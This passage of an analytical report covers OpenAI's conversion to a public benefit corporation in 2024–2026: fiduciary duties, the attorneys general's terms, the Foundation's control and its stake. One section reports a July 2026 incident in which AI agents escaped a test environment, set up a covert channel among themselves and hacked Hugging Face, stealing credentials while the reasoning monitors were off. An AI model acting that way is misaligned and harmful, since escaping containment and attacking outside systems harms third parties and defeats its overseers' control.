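# OpenAI's blog posts on becoming a public benefit corporation, 2024–2025

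## OpenAI's old structure and the December 2024 plan to change it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, OpenAI, Inc. ("the nonprofit"), which set up a for-profit company beneath it in 2019. Between December 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI published four posts about turning that company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of others the company affects, and a stated public benefit. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 27 December 2024) proposed that the PBC run the business while the nonprofit turned to philanthropy. *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 5 May 2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (11 September 2025), by the board's chair, Bret Taylor, put the nonprofit's future stake in the PBC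 at more than $100 billion. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 28 October 2025) announced that the change was complete and that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controlled the new OpenAI Group PBC and held shares in it worth about $130 billion.

### The charity and the company beneath it

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission, as later worded, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

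The founders doubted the charitable form early on. In its April 2025 answer to a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI (2025) recounted that Musk had leaned from the start toward an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside. By 2017 all four wanted a for-profit entity, and Musk had a wealth manager register a Delaware PBC for the purpose. The other three refused, because Musk wanted initial control of it, and Musk left the board in February 2018. (This is one side's account in a bitter lawsuit, though it quotes emails from the time.)

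In 2019 the board created a for-profit company, OpenAI, L.P., which had to pursue the nonprofit's mission and answered to the nonprofit's board. Under its "capped profit" structure, investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit, and anything above the limit went to the nonprofit. Investors signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.

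Brockman explained online in 2019 that OpenAI had not used a PBC because it needed to write its own rules, including a duty to OpenAI's Charter (its 2018 statement of principles), capped returns and full nonprofit control. Not for Private Gain, an April 2025 open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, cited that explanation. It is awkward for the December 2024 plan because it shows that OpenAI's leaders already knew about the PBC in 2019 and thought it lacked the rules they cared about.

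### What the law asks of directors

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care. In an ordinary company, they owe it to the company and its shareholders. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe the duty to its purpose. The open letter relies on a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision, *Oberly v. Kirby*, which held that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets."

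At OpenAI this duty extended to the for-profit company. Not for Private Gain explained in a follow-up letter that the company had rewritten its managers' duties by contract to match the nonprofit's, and that the nonprofit had full management control. The people in charge therefore had both the power and the obligation to forgo a profitable product if the mission required it.

A charity's beneficiaries are usually too scattered to enforce such a duty. In most states, only the attorney general has the power and standing to step in when a charity's directors breach their duties or its money is misdirected (Carlson and Calder, *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets*, 2021). Two attorneys general supervise OpenAI, because it is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California. California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable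 trusts and protecting their assets (California Government Code, *Section 12598*, 2024). Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, eleven weeks before the December post.

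A PBC's board, by contrast, must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding legal document), under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. The statute doesn't rank these interests or provide a formula for weighing them. Directors also owe no duty under it to the people the public benefit is supposed to help. A director satisfies the balancing rule with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."

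Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can sue over the balance, though in a listed company $2 million worth is enough. At OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, 2% would have been a little over $3 billion. A PBC must also give its stockholders a statement every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but the statute doesn't require it to publish the statement.

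OpenAI drew up its plan before any court had ruled on these duties. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the first ruling, of 29 July 2026. A private PBC had taken financing from two existing investors that would raise their ownership from about 25% to nearly 85% once their debt converted into shares. Other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated it, and the court dismissed the case. It held that PBC directors who sell control cannot seek only the best price, as directors of an ordinary Delaware company must, and that the statute protects their balancing decisions when those are informed and disinterested. This makes a PBC board hard to sue whether it favors its mission or profit.

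The main legal objection to the December plan was that moving control from the charity's board to a PBC's board would replace a duty to the public, which an attorney general can enforce, with a duty to balance interests, which only shareholders can enforce. The open letter added that those shareholders would have strong financial reasons to favor returns. That slightly overstates the problem, since the nonprofit would itself have been a large shareholder and could presumably have met the 2% threshold to sue. But its suit would have faced the same lenient test as any other shareholder's.

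### The case OpenAI made in December 2024

OpenAI's argument began with its need for capital. Donors had given $137 million in cash, plus computing credits. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion, and by the end of 2024 major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. The court filing adds that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 67 times the computing power of GPT-3 and nearly 1.2 million times that of GPT-1, released in 2018.

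Donations clearly could not cover this, and the signatories of the open letter do not argue that they could, but they dispute what the money is for. Brockman said in 2019 that the true mission was for AGI to go well for humanity, whoever built it, and the Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. On that reading, OpenAI's need for capital matters to the charity only if humanity does better with OpenAI in front. OpenAI can reply that, under the same Charter, it must be at the cutting edge to have any influence over AGI's effects. That position is reasonable, but OpenAI assumes it in the December post without defending it. The signatories counter with some force that the main thing that distinguished OpenAI from its rivals was the nonprofit control it was proposing to drop.

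OpenAI next argued that investors, at this scale, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." There is decent evidence for this. In a letter of 15 May 2025 to California's attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of the structure, but they named none and gave no count. The terms that other investors obtained are more persuasive. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, and Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reports that the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not completed its change to a for-profit structure within two years. The Peak's *OpenAI closes record funding round*, citing documents seen by the New York Times, reports that the money would turn into debt in that case. heise online's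 *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co* adds that investors could instead try to negotiate a larger block of shares. These reports probably describe different parts of one convertible instrument. OpenAI's own court filing broadly confirms them, stating that investors had insisted on terms that freed them from some commitments, or let them redeem their money with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure.

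The December post mentions none of this. A reader would have taken its remark about conventional equity as a judgment about future fundraising, but OpenAI had already accepted $6.6 billion with a deadline attached. If anything, the terms support the post's premise, though they also meant that the board might have to repay billions if it picked the wrong structure. It wasn't only deciding which structure would best serve the mission. The open letter asked the attorneys general to find out whether the board had formally approved a round on those terms. The press had reported the terms in October, but OpenAI left them out of its public explanation of why it needed to change, even though they were a major reason.

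OpenAI also wrote that its existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission." As the open letter points out, a charity's board may look after its investors insofar as that helps the mission, for instance by paying them well enough that they invest again, but it may not give up some of the mission for their benefit. In a PBC, investors' interests count in their own right. OpenAI's statement was therefore accurate, but it described the 2019 structure working as intended. Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that this structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission, and the letter's signatories wanted to know what had turned the safeguards into obstacles by the following year. OpenAI's explanation in December was mostly that the amounts of money involved had grown.

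Under OpenAI's plan, the for-profit would become a PBC with ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would swap its interest in the old company for PBC shares, at a valuation set by independent financial advisers, and would hire its own staff to pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI never states outright in the post that the nonprofit would lose control, but the Delaware Department of Justice read the original proposal as removing the nonprofit from oversight of the business. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reported in *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion but departures point to difficult transition* (2024) that OpenAI had told investors in October that the nonprofit would keep a minority stake and its board would no longer direct the company.

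OpenAI argued that the old arrangement made it hard for the nonprofit to do much besides control the company. The open letter replied that the nonprofit had made grants all along, about $10.3 million in fiscal 2020 and $2.6 million in fiscal 2023. Those are small sums for an organisation of this size, and OpenAI has a point that a claim on distant profits is hard to spend. That is a reason to give the nonprofit shares it can sell, but not to take away its control of the company. The signatories also doubted that general philanthropy would serve the nonprofit's specific purpose at all, and compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

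### Ordinary shares and who controls the company

An ordinary share usually carries a claim on the company's profits and a vote on its directors. The capped-profit structure was strange to investors because of its profit rights, while nonprofit control concerns who chooses the directors. OpenAI complained in its filing that the old "profit interests" were less familiar than conventional equity, but a company can change how it pays investors without changing who appoints its board. The open letter raised this objection in April 2025, saying that OpenAI had not explained why simplifying its capital structure required ending the nonprofit's control.

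The two may be linked. OpenAI had warned its investors that it might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash in research. An investor putting in billions might reasonably pay less for shares, even ordinary ones, if the board is free to do that. OpenAI apparently made a version of this argument elsewhere. Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, a Reuters story from April 2025, reports that OpenAI argued it needed to remove the nonprofit's controlling role to raise funds.

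On 31 March 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, part of which it would pass on to co-investors. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes two payments. The first, of $10 billion, would come in April. The second would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025 (or, in some circumstances, early 2026), and $10 billion if it did not. A waterfall is the order in which a company pays out money to those with a claim on it, so the published condition concerned payouts and did not mention who controls the company. The press described the condition more loosely. NBC Philadelphia reported that SoftBank's own share would shrink from $30 billion to $20 billion, which matches SoftBank's figures, but presented the provision as pressure on OpenAI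 "to convert into a for-profit entity."

In May 2025 OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control after all, and SoftBank did not withdraw. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) reported Altman's statement that SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion. Altman also said the new arrangement was good enough for investors that "they're happy to continue to fund us," according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Altman had an interest in saying so, but SoftBank did pay the remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025, two months after OpenAI finished the change with the Foundation in control. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) gives the round's total, including co-investors, as $41 billion.

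That payment is weaker evidence than it looks, because SoftBank had signed the contract before the reversal and OpenAI had changed its payouts as agreed by the time SoftBank paid. SoftBank's next deal is better evidence, because SoftBank made it knowing who appointed the directors. *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (SoftBank, 2026) records that SoftBank agreed in February 2026 to put another $30 billion into OpenAI Group PBC. It paid the second $10 billion instalment on 1 July, according to *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (SoftBank, 2026).

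So OpenAI did not need to end nonprofit control to raise money on this scale. It is harder to tell whether control cost OpenAI anything, since nobody can observe the price investors would have paid without it. Investors may also have accepted the nonprofit's control because they expected it to interfere very little. How reasonable that expectation was depends on the powers the nonprofit kept.

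## Who controls the company: the May 2025 reversal and the attorneys general's terms

Not for Private Gain, an open letter published in April 2025, argued that the December plan would end or endanger five safeguards Altman had named in his 2023 testimony to Congress: nonprofit control, directors with a duty to the mission, a majority-independent board, capped profits, and a rule that reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. The letter also argued that a charity has no legal power to take a step that clearly threatens its own purpose, and it asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

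A group of former OpenAI employees made a similar case that month in a brief they offered to the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit. They called the charity's control of the for-profit a "fundamental safeguard" and said it had been critical to attracting and keeping talented staff. If some staff joined because a charity was in charge, OpenAI had already benefited from the control it now proposed to drop. OpenAI's lawyers didn't dispute this, and OpenAI quoted the brief in a 15 May letter to California's attorney general as support for the structure it had set up in 2019.

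The Markup (2025) reported in January that the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wanted to know how OpenAI would move assets out of the charity. Meanwhile, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she wanted the safety mission to come before the company's financial interests, and she wanted the nonprofit to keep control and be treated fairly in both money and access to technology.

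On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the for-profit. It said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general. Jennings' office described its part more bluntly, as "engagement and prompting." The two accounts are compatible, though the attorneys general presumably had more influence than the civic leaders because, unlike most of them, they could take the board to court. Altman told employees that the nonprofit oversaw and controlled the for-profit and that this "will not change." He accurately described the structure then in force, but the plan OpenAI had published four months earlier would have ended that control.

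### Appointing directors and binding them

OpenAI had not said what "control" would consist of. In a follow-up letter that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) called the reversal a possible step in the right direction, but argued that a power to appoint directors is weaker than a duty to put the mission first. If the nonprofit fired a director of the PBC for favoring profit, the successor would face the same facts, with the same legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against the mission, and might feel bound to make the same choice.

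This argument is slightly overstated. Under Delaware's lenient test, a director who wants to favor the mission can nearly always do so, and the nonprofit could appoint directors who want to. But the mission did lose some protection, because the old company's operating agreement bound its managers to it. If the nonprofit can only appoint directors, the mission depends on whom it picks and how closely it watches them.

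If the nonprofit had few powers over the company, the attorneys general would also have little to enforce. The letter's signatories therefore asked for the PBC's certificate of incorporation to include a primary duty to the mission, enforced either through wider powers for the nonprofit or by some other means.

OpenAI's letter of 15 May responded to a different petition, from a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, but it gave some of the missing details. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them "at any time, for any reason," and would have to consent to a change of mission or a sale of the company. This settled whether the nonprofit could fire directors, which the press had reported as undecided. But the letter also confirmed that those directors would balance the mission against other interests, so the critics' main objection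 still applied.

### The terms of October 2025

The attorneys general obtained part of the missing duty over the next five months. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, records OpenAI's commitments to Bonta. The next day, Jennings issued a statement of no objection with nearly the same conditions.

The Foundation's control of OpenAI Group PBC starts with Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds. As long as it does, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. Only that board can give up the Class N shares. These are separate from the Foundation's ordinary shares, so the Foundation could sell its whole financial stake and still choose the directors, as Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition pointed out (Bracy 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch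 from nonprofit status*).

OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the article of its certificate that states its mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares that vote in elections of directors (with an exception for some shares issued in acquisitions);
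- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

These are protections against someone dismantling the structure. They give the Foundation no vote on products, prices, budgets or research.

The Foundation has a more direct role in safety. On "safety and security issues," the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Critics had asked for this duty, but it applies only to these decisions. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require safety measures or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an approval right over the company's safety and security actions. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director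 of the PBC but can attend all its board and committee meetings.

The remaining terms mostly help the attorneys general monitor the company. The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Bonta can hire experts to review these changes at the Foundation's expense, but he has no veto and would have to go to court if he objected. OpenAI Group must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires of a PBC.

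### A model release, a lobbying campaign and a director's removal

The nonprofit kept most of its old authority over whether a model is safe to release. If OpenAI's managers want to release a model that the company's risk thresholds allow, but Kolter's committee thinks it needs more safeguards, the committee can require them or stop the release. Neither the committee's members nor the PBC's directors are allowed to consider the lost revenue. If the committee backed down for commercial reasons, an attorney general could take action against its members for breaching their duty to the charity.

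The committee's approval right has two weak points. OpenAI has not published the contract that contains it or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, so outsiders don't know how far "safety and security" extends. The Foundation's full board could also presumably narrow that authority. It would have to notify California before any material change, but most of its members are also directors of the company whose release is in dispute.

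If the company were deciding whether to lobby against a state law requiring outside audits of its models, it would not need the Foundation's approval. Unless the lobbying counted as a safety and security issue, the PBC's directors could weigh the cost of the audits to shareholders. The old operating agreement would have made that cost secondary to the mission. In *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regretted this gap and named lobbying as a decision in which commercial interests might conflict with the mission.

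A fight over a safety law is arguably a safety issue itself, and the wording is probably broad enough to cover it. But someone would have to make that argument, and the people best placed to do so are mostly the directors who approved the lobbying. Otherwise, the Foundation's remedy is to replace directors, which is a drastic response to a single campaign.

The third case is whether investors can remove a director because they think the director takes the mission too seriously. OpenAI's May letter and both attorneys general's terms call the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole", but not its power to remove them. Not For Private Gain found the reason in the PBC's certificate, which also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

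If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, the other shareholders hold 74% and need 66.7%. About 90% of their shares would have to support the removal. Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company when the recapitalization closed, so it could have blocked a removal simply by not voting for it. (The company also has Class B shares, and the figures would change if those carry a different number of votes.)

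Removing a director becomes easier for other shareholders as the Foundation's stake shrinks. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that the stake may have dropped to 22.3% after OpenAI's March 2026 funding round. At that level, about 86% of the other shares would be enough to remove a director. If the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, 67% would be enough. The Foundation would still appoint the successor, so investors could not install their own candidate. But they could put pressure on an independent-minded director, so the Foundation is less free to sell its stake without losing control than it appears.

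### One group of people on two boards

In *Our structure*, OpenAI claims "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" but doesn't compare itself with other companies. The claim has some substance relative to an ordinary PBC, since Delaware law doesn't require a charity to choose the directors or a committee of that charity to be able to stop a release. The claim is weaker relative to OpenAI's own earlier structure. Not For Private Gain judged the October terms a substantial improvement on the December plan but a "significant downgrade" from the nonprofit's former control over management.

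The biggest difficulty is that the two boards were almost the same. When the recapitalization closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the PBC's board, with Kolter the exception. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to make the mission and commercial success advance together and "to avoid fragmented governance." This reasoning has some merit, since two boards with different members could give managers conflicting instructions, and directors who know the business well can oversee it better.

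But a controlling board is useful mainly when it disagrees with the board it controls. Here, the people deciding whether the company's directors have neglected the mission would mostly be judging themselves. OpenAI agreed to train the shared directors each year on their separate duties, which might help a conscientious director notice a conflict. The training would do little to overcome a director's reluctance to overrule a decision they had made in the other role.

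Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, objected more bluntly, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Taken literally, that claim is hard to reconcile with the nonprofit board's firing of Altman as chief executive in November 2023. But the board took him back the same month, after nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported him. The episode suggests that the board's legal power was real but very difficult to use against the company's staff.

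Firing the chief executive may have since become harder. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an item in an e-commerce newsletter, the company's October 2025 bylaws require two thirds of its non-employee directors to agree. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The analysis came from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. The PBC's board had eight such directors in mid-2026, so any three could have kept Altman in place. The Foundation could still get around such a block by replacing directors first.

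The Foundation also lost its special right to govern AGI. Before October 2025, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, which left the nonprofit free to decide that AGI should not be a commercial product. The committee can still stop an AGI system it considers unsafe, but if the system is safe enough to release, the Foundation no longer has a separate right to decide who should own it or whether anyone should profit from it. Not For Private Gain acknowledged that such a right would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public.

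### How the Foundation has used its control

There is some evidence that the committee does more than approve what the company gives it. Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model. He said its requests for more information had held up other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. This answers part of Weissman's charge, though the public record of his testimony does not show when the delays happened, how long they lasted or what worried the committee. Some of the delays may have happened before the October terms, since the committee already existed then.

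Taylor's testimony at the same trial was less reassuring. Asked whether the Foundation had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." It is reasonable for researchers to work at the company, but Taylor chairs both boards, and his answer left out the oversight that the attorneys general had required of the Foundation.

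A far more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's reports and other sources. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised channel. Around 700 joined the attack, running code on Hugging Face's servers and stealing credentials.

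OpenAI had warnings. In May, its staff noticed agents communicating on a makeshift message board. On 27 June, its responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

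None of this involved a decision to release a model, so the committee's best-known power did not apply. But its remit also covers the development of models, and decisions to keep testing after such warnings look like safety decisions. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but not whether anyone told it about the earlier problems. The committee consists of part-time directors, who can hardly stop something they don't know about. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence, as of early September, that the Foundation employed anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, and the Foundation still had no chief executive.

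The same review rated OpenAI's compliance with each of the attorneys general's terms. It found the Class N rights intact but called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on three points: putting only the mission first in safety decisions, giving the Foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. The last is partly a dispute about the word "independent," and the PBC's board decides which of its directors qualify. Altman was the only director who worked for OpenAI, but six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July and run companies that are OpenAI customers.

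OpenAI also had until late October 2026 to give the Foundation a second director who did not sit on the company's board. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue intended goals) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer at the company, as the terms require.

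Christiano substantially improves the committee's expertise as its second specialist in AI safety who has no duty to the company's shareholders. His addition does less for the balance of the Foundation's board, where nine of the eleven directors still also served on the company's board.

California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, and Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). He sued the company on 16 November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). He also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).

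A state can bring claims like those against a company that no charity controls. The October terms also let Bonta ask whether the Foundation's directors did their duty. To succeed, he would probably have to show what the committee knew before the attack and what it did about it.

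## What the nonprofit gave up and received, and Musk's lawsuit over it

The nonprofit was also entitled to all returns above the caps set for investors and employees. In October 2025 it exchanged that claim for ordinary shares and a warrant, which lets it receive or buy more shares later if a condition is met.

### What the caps were worth

OpenAI capped returns for investors in its first funding round at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have been worth $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor keeps all $3 billion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the Foundation now holds the same regular equity as everyone else. It therefore gains from the first dollar of growth but gets only its percentage of a windfall.

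According to the Midas Project, a watchdog group, OpenAI's leaders once promised that if the company succeeded, the caps would send "orders of magnitude" more money to the nonprofit than to investors. Brockman said that "all but a fraction" of the money would return to the world. The blogger thezvi quotes the group's account of these promises in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

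Whether shares are better than caps for the nonprofit depends on how large OpenAI becomes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the caps let investors and employees take $1 trillion between them before the nonprofit got anything. Ignoring the warrant and any new shares, the two arrangements compare like this:

| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part with 26% of the shares |
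|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The break-even point is always about 1.35 times the combined caps. The nonprofit does better with shares below that point, but soon gets far more under the caps once the total passes it.

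Small chances of a huge outcome therefore matter a lot. If OpenAI had a 98% chance of ending up worth $500 billion and a 2% chance of $10 trillion, the two claims would each be worth roughly $180 billion on average. At a 5% chance of $10 trillion, the caps would be worth $450 billion and the shares about $254 billion. This is roughly thezvi's argument. He dismisses a projection that valued OpenAI at $30.9 trillion as silly, partly because each extra dollar of profit matters less than the last, but he maintains that most of OpenAI's expected profit comes from profits beyond $1 trillion.

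That seems right about the averages, but a charity can do a good deal with $130 billion now, while it would have to wait to see whether a 2% chance of $9 trillion produced any money. The caps worked more like insurance for the public, which would pay out if one company captured a large part of the economy. The Foundation still has some of that insurance, but much less.

### OpenAI's reason for dropping the caps

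In OpenAI's May 2025 post, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many great AGI companies.

This is an odd reason, because competition makes the caps matter less. If several companies sell similar AI, they hold down each other's profits, and few of OpenAI's investors will ever reach their caps. The caps would cost investors much only if OpenAI pulled far ahead of its rivals, and then Altman's premise would be wrong. An investor who insists on uncapped shares presumably sees some chance of OpenAI pulling that far ahead.

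Competition for investors is a better argument. Investors can buy uncapped shares in OpenAI's rivals, so OpenAI may have to offer the same. When Altman spoke about the change that month, he gave a reason closer to this one. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that demand for AI tools had far outrun expectations, and that more capital would make it easier to buy other companies "and other normal things companies would do."

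The caps had also become less useful to the nonprofit as OpenAI raised more money, because each new investor had a claim ahead of the nonprofit's. If the $41 billion that SoftBank and its co-investors put in during 2025 had carried even a tenfold cap, those investors could have received $410 billion before the nonprofit received anything from their stake. A nonprofit in that position might reasonably prefer shares. Altman didn't make this argument in the post, though it supports the change better than the one he made.

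He also described the change as "not a sale," which is accurate because no outsider bought the business. But the nonprofit gave up something valuable, and its directors had the same duty as a seller to get enough for it.

### From $30 billion to $130 billion

The nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the company in November 2023, in addition to its claim on profits above the caps. In January 2025 the press reported that it might receive about $30 billion under the December plan. Not For Private Gain calculated that this would have given the nonprofit between 9% and 19% of the company, based on the $340 billion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly raising money and its latest valuation at the time, $157 billion.

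In September 2025 Taylor announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. By the end of October it was about $130 billion, or 26%, which implies the whole company was worth $500 billion. Current and former employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47%.

Much of that increase came from the rise in OpenAI's value. A 9% stake would have been worth about $45 billion in October, and a 19% stake about $95 billion. The larger percentage the nonprofit received therefore added between $35 billion and $85 billion. The nonprofit also kept control of the company, which it would have lost under the December plan. If the January report was accurate, OpenAI had been considering paying the nonprofit much less, even though it would have given up much more.

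### The warrant

According to OpenAI, the Foundation holds a warrant that will give it "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets.

A tenfold rise over 15 years works out at about 16.6% a year. If OpenAI never issued another share, it would need to be worth more than $5 trillion in 2040. In practice the figure would be higher, because selling new shares increases a company's valuation without increasing the price of each share. (In his October post Taylor called the condition a "valuation milestone," which blurs this difference.)

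Not For Private Gain objected that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when the public might need caution, and that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releasing models. The worry is legitimate, but the terms OpenAI has published weaken it. The payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so the Foundation gains nothing by reaching the threshold early, and a delay of a few months in 2027 would hardly affect the payout. The committee's members are also barred from considering stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions, which presumably includes the Foundation's own, since it is a stockholder.

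The old caps gave the nonprofit an even bigger stake in extreme success, since it would have received everything above them. The warrant adds a deadline. If the share price is just short of the target in the late 2030s, billions of dollars for the Foundation will depend on the next year or two of growth, which would give its directors a reason not to slow the company down.

### Why outsiders can't judge the exchange

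Not For Private Gain sensibly proposed testing whether the shares and the warrant together were worth as much as the nonprofit's old stake and its claim on above-cap profits, using the financial projections that OpenAI gave its investors. The group thought the exchange was unlikely to pass, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the calculation, because the company has not disclosed the caps in force by 2025 or the full terms of the warrant.

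The missing caps could change the answer. If they totaled $300 billion, the break-even point would be about $405 billion, less than OpenAI was already worth, and the nonprofit would have made a poor trade. If they totaled $3 trillion, the break-even point would be about $4 trillion, and the trade would look generous to the nonprofit.

Investors have a similar problem with the warrant. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) says they cannot model how much it might dilute them because the number of shares it covers is undisclosed. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which leaked in June 2026, don't settle the matter. Quartz (2026) reports a loss of $41.55 billion from changes in the value of "convertible interests and warrant liability," but nobody could work out the Foundation's terms from that combined figure.

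Some evidence suggests the terms were fair to the nonprofit. Independent financial advisers counselled its board, which approved the terms unanimously. Delaware's attorney general had her own investment bank, and California's decision not to object relied on the exchange being fair to the charity. These people presumably saw numbers that the public hasn't, so their acceptance should carry some weight. But advisers who assess a deal like this usually ask whether the price falls within a reasonable range, and a price within that range may not be the best the charity could have got. The board was also negotiating against a deadline, and billions of dollars from SoftBank depended on the recapitalization.

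Some of the missing information may come out if OpenAI sells shares to the public. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI submitted a confidential filing in June 2026 for a possible listing. A public prospectus would almost certainly have to describe a warrant this large.

### The Foundation's wealth and its grants

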